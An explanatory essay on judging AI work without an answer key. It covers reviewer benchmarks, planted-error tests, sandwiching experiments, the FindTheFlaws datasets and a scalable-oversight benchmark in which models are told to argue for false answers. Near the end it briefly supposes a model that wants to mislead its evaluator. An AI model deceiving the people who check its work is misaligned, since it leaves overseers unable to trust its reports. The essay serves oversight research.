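Some of the work people most want AI models to do, such as new research, has no reference solution because nobody knows the answer yet. Evaluators can still compare reviewers. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review research papers, pools the flaws different reviewers report and measures what share of the pool each one found. A system called Reviewer2 found 64% of the critical flaws in the pool, and human reviews found 31%.

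A flaw that every reviewer missed isn't in the pool, so true detection rates are lower than the measured ones for everyone. The comparison also favours reviewers who list every flaw they find, whereas people often mention only those that would change their verdict. The model that checked the reported flaws rarely rejected any, particularly vague ones, so some of the flaws in the pool are probably not real.

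Planted errors can still be used to test a reviewer when nobody knows whether a paper's conclusion is true, because the person who alters the paper knows what changed. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* uses changes that a careful reader can catch without outside knowledge, because each contradicts something elsewhere in the same manuscript. In one, the introduction gives a 2.5-fold speed-up while the results still report 2.25. In another, a statement that the training and test data don't overlap is changed to say that they are the same.

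AI reviewers often miss altered passages of this general kind. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), one system found 20% of the errors planted in papers' claims, and another found 10% of those planted in their reasoning. Some systems report only their five to ten most important comments, so they may have detected more errors than they reported. Human and AI reviewers flagged largely different paragraphs, which is a reason to use both. Finding contradictions shows that a reviewer reads closely, but not that it would catch errors in a paper that is internally consistent.

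### Solved problems with the key withheld

Oversight researchers instead take problems with known answers and hide the answers from the evaluator, who has to judge a solution as if nobody knew them. In one version, called sandwiching, the AI model is better at the task than the evaluator but worse than experts. The evaluator tries some form of help, such as a debate between two models, and researchers use the experts' answers to check whether the help worked.

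FindTheFlaws is a collection of five datasets for such experiments, covering medicine, law, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammatical rules. Each problem comes with a long solution that experts have confirmed as correct or marked as flawed, and most flawed solutions have notes on what is wrong.

The medical part shows how hard it can be to judge answers without a key. Recchia and colleagues mostly chose exam questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and gave its arguments to clinicians who could search the internet but couldn't see the key. The clinicians typically spent 29 minutes on each question. On the 222 questions that the researchers considered reliable, individual clinicians accepted 92% of the correct answers but rejected only 44% of the flawed ones. They would have been right more often overall if they had called every answer flawed. In a comparison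 of 125 flawed answers, two clinicians' accounts of the error matched only 34% of the time.

Noticing that something is wrong and naming it are separate skills. GPT-4o was nearly as good as stronger models at telling correct science solutions from flawed ones, but much worse at identifying the error. Both people and models struggled most with explanations that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. An evaluator who checks only the final answer would pass these, so tests with withheld keys should score the stated reason as well. (The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are likely to do better.)

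Results on solved problems may not carry over to unsolved ones, for several reasons. One is that the researchers removed disputed cases to make the scoring fair, but new research consists largely of such cases. They set aside 97 of the 319 medical questions because neither clinician agreed with the key. In the surgery dataset, they excluded sentences that only one of two reviewers had faulted, which made up 44% of all faulted sentences.

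The errors may also be of the wrong kind. Experts and models wrote some of the flawed solutions on request, and a model that really wanted to mislead its evaluator might make different errors. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) has the same problem. It has a model argue for the true answer and then for a false one, and compares how much the judge believes each answer. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 and the false one 0.6, honesty has an advantage of log 0.8 − log 0.6, or 0.29.

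Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use this measure because a judge's accuracy can be misleading. A judge who believes everything a mostly truthful model says will be accurate without checking anything, but would give the model no advantage for being honest, since both probabilities would be 1. The benchmark still relies on models that lie when told to and on questions with known answers. The researchers acknowledge that methods that do well on it may work only where such answers exist.

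The evaluator's knowledge can also differ between solved and open problems. Old exam questions may be in an AI judge's training data, in which case withholding the key doesn't really hide the answers. Human evaluators know that a solved problem has an answer, and perhaps roughly what it should look like, but they may not know whether an open problem has one.

Developers can narrow these gaps, though these suggestions rest on reasoning alone. They can mix recently solved problems into a batch of unsolved ones without saying which are which, so that evaluators read both with the same care. They can separately check any part of the work that has an answer key, by rerunning code, looking up citations or running proofs through a proof checker. They can also record each evaluator's verdict and reasons, and score them against what turned out to be true once someone repeats the experiment or finds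 the mistake.
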